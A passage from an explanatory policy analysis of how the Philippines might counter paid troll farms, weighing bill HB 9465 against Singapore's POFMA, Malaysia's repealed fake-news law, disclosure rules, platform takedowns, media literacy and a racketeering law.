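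The intent requirement would protect many of those operators from conviction, though not from arrest or a long court case. The strategist is more exposed because she writes the plan, knows its purpose and recruits the others, so her own files could prove both knowledge and intent. If the law worked well, strategists would probably go to prison more often than anyone else of importance in a troll farm.

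"Small fry" covers both ordinary users and operators, who face quite different risks. Users are better protected because the bill exempts sharing without knowledge and harmful intent, which already addresses much of the danger to them. Operators would benefit more from a lower minimum sentence and a rule that rewarded early testimony against an employer.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's law on online falsehoods, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), took effect in October 2019. Ministers can issue orders under it when they consider a factual statement false and action to be in the public interest. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases and the following orders:

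| Order | Effect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correction Direction | The person responsible posts a correction | 146 |
| Targeted Correction Direction | A platform shows a correction to users who saw the falsehood | 39 |
| General Correction Direction | Platforms or media carry a correction for everyone | 5 |
| Stop Communication or Disabling Direction | The person responsible stops spreading the falsehood, or a platform blocks it | 0 |
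| Account Restriction Direction | A platform restricts fake accounts or bots | 0 |
| Access Blocking Order | Internet providers block a site | 5 |
| Access Disabling Order | A platform blocks an outlet that broke conditions imposed for repeated falsehoods | 3 |

POFMA also contains criminal offences, and the POFMA Office's *Media Centre* announced in March 2026 that a man would face charges under it. But ministers have mostly used the law to attach corrections to posts that stay online. They have never used its power to restrict accounts, the one most relevant to troll farms. Singapore has a separate foreign interference law for some of that work, and used it in July 2024 to order platforms to block 95 accounts.

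These figures count how often the government used POFMA and don't measure whether falsehoods became less common. The nearest thing to evidence of an effect is a 2023 survey with 1,004 responses, described in *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024) from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Over half of respondents thought the act effectively prevented falsehoods from spreading, and slightly more than a third thought it stopped people creating them. In each of ten examples, more than 80% said they believed the official clarification over the original post. RSIS concludes that POFMA is "fit for purpose", but the survey measured opinions and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the act reduced disinformation.

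Corrections may not always deter publishers. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, says The Online Citizen kept publishing false and misleading content despite 24 correction directions over six years. Readers may still have benefited from the corrections. A persistent publisher is easier to correct than a troll farm, which can abandon a 200-peso account as soon as an order arrives.

Ministers act on only a small part of what the public reports. MDDI (2025) told parliament that people had sent in 1,276 reports of possible falsehoods since 2021, and that 37 concerned falsehoods that led to nine directions. Many of the others may have been about opinions or true statements. MDDI's answer doesn't include the number that were false.

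Some Philippine officials want to follow Singapore. Manila Bulletin's *Social media regulation?* (2025) reports that Representative Zia Alonto Adiong called for similar regulation because false news kept spreading. Ronda's *DICT to Meta* (2025) reports that DICT Secretary Henry Aguda wanted Meta to enforce its standards in the Philippines as strictly as it does in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Their best argument is that a platform has more reason to cooperate where a government can give it binding orders. Corrections, unlike prosecution, also don't require anyone to identify the author first.

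Cepeda reports that Jonathan Corpus Ong, who co-wrote the 2018 troll-farm study and now heads the Sigla Research Center, argues that Singapore's model would not work in the Philippines. There is good reason to agree with him, because one party has governed Singapore since 1959, while rival camps in the Philippines hire trolls and take turns running the executive. Many Filipinos would see a minister's correction as one more partisan post. Adiong and Aguda are probably right that Meta would obey more orders, but that would help only if people trusted the officials who issued them.

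Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act of 2018 was closer to HB 9465, with prison terms of up to six years. The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had accused the police of responding slowly to a shooting. The police disputed his timing. They also investigated Mahathir Mohamad, then the opposition leader, after he said someone had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the election that May. He explained his decision to drop the act at a press conference with Singapore's prime minister, according to Marketing-Interactive's *PM Lee stands by falsehood bill*. The upper house blocked the first repeal bill in 2018, and parliament completed the repeal in December 2019.

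The Malaysian act was in active use for only a few weeks before the government changed, too short to judge its effect on disinformation. But its use in that period shows how quickly police can use such a law against a critic of their own work and an opposition candidate. No conviction of a troll-farm operator or client under the act is known.

### Alternatives to prison

**Disclosure of payments**, which senators recommended in 2022, would remove the need to prove falsehood or harm. If Congress required campaigns, agencies and influencers to report paid political posts, the offence would be hiding a payment. Investigators would still have to find the payment, but advertising agencies with corporate clients keep accounts and have reputations to protect.

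Compliance is the main difficulty. The European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers for a 2024 review and found that 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% consistently disclosed it as advertising. Influencers might be even less willing to disclose political advertising. Sponsorship labels do help people recognise advertising and make them slightly less favourable to the brand, according to a 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues. No comparable evidence shows that a disclosure law has reduced covert political campaigning in the Philippines.

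**Platforms** can remove a whole network at once without a trial, and they can see signals that outsiders can't. In 2019 Facebook removed 200 Philippine pages, groups and accounts and linked them to a network organised by Nic Gabunada, who had run Duterte's social media campaign in 2016. Facebook did not prove who paid for the network.

In 2020, Facebook took down a network it traced to China, with 155 accounts and 130,000 followers. Replacing the followers would take much longer than replacing the accounts. PCIJ's *Have you come across pro-China propaganda?* (2025) says that Chinese operations have since become "smarter and slicker". In April 2026, PCIJ (2026) found another coordinated network of fake accounts, which was amplifying the Chinese embassy's attacks on PCIJ.

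The best comparative evidence comes from Twitter, which removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that misinformation then fell among both the removed users and their followers. The attack itself also changed what people posted, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall the removals caused. This is still better evidence of an effect than there is for POFMA, because the study measured what users shared.

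In August 2026, House officials urged the National Telecommunications Commission and other agencies to block pages carrying Chinese misinformation the way they block pornography sites, according to Quismorio (2026) in *Crack down on them like porn sites*. An internet provider can block a whole website, but it can't block a single Facebook page without Meta's help, because the connection is encrypted.

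Media literacy teaching has the strongest experimental evidence of these measures. The Rappler analysis on MEXC reports that Nikko Balbedina, the editor on the bill's working group, wants it to start in the first years of school. HB 9465 would also require platforms to support it, according to Manila Bulletin.

Results depend heavily on how much teaching people get. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short set of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among educated internet users in India, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural Indian sample. In a later trial in the Indian state of Bihar, about 13,500 teenagers took several classes over 14 weeks. They became better at judging information, and the improvement was still there four months later.

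Correcting individual posts does less. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Short corrections from other users slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, but often by too little to be statistically significant. The effects were even smaller in the United Kingdom.

None of these experiments measured whether troll farms lost business. Teaching might help people reject a false evacuation order, but it would do less against true praise from invented people.

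**Freedom of information** could expose clients who pay with public money. If the governor's office hired a PR firm for "event support", a journalist could request the contract and ask what the event was. The law wouldn't reveal a private donor's payment. Bulatlat reports that both chambers had passed versions of a Freedom of Information bill by June 2026. No study appears to have tested whether such laws reduce disinformation, so the argument for this one is that it would help trace official spending.

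### A racketeering law

In the November radio interview in which he called for something more specific than libel law, Ombudsman Remulla also proposed a Philippine version of the US Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) to target the heads of criminal groups, Magbanua reports. Remulla said the American law exists because direct evidence against such leaders is hard to obtain. His proposal was mainly about organised crime and corruption.

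RICO makes it a crime to run an organisation's affairs through a pattern of listed crimes, at least two of them within ten years. Prosecutors can present separate acts by different people as parts of one enterprise, and the leader needn't have committed each act personally. If a PR firm ran estafa schemes and forged official documents for several clients, prosecutors could use a law like RICO to try its owner, its managers and anyone else who helped direct the enterprise together.

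Under a racketeering law, a client who bought one campaign might not count as part of the enterprise. The law would also have to list the underlying crimes. Posting praise under 200 invented identities would remain legal unless Congress included covert political campaigning in that list. If Congress included libel or HB 9465's false information offence, a newsroom facing several complaints could be accused of racketeering.

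Remulla also criticised the Supreme Court's 2016 plunder ruling in favour of former president Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo. Under that ruling, prosecutors must identify a main plunderer and prove that this person benefited. Critics say officials can avoid liability by moving money through intermediaries and shell companies, much as campaigns use "make-believe firms". A racketeering law might make such arrangements easier to use as evidence of an enterprise, but investigators would still have to find them.

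RICO helped US prosecutors convict the heads of New York's Mafia families in 1986, but the prosecutors also had extensive recordings from hidden microphones and wiretaps. Philippine law allows wiretaps for only a short list of crimes, such as espionage, rebellion and kidnapping. Without recordings, financial records or a willing witness, prosecutors using Remulla's law would have as much trouble reaching the governor's rival as they would under HB 9465. No evidence has emerged that a racketeering law has reduced political trolling anywhere.
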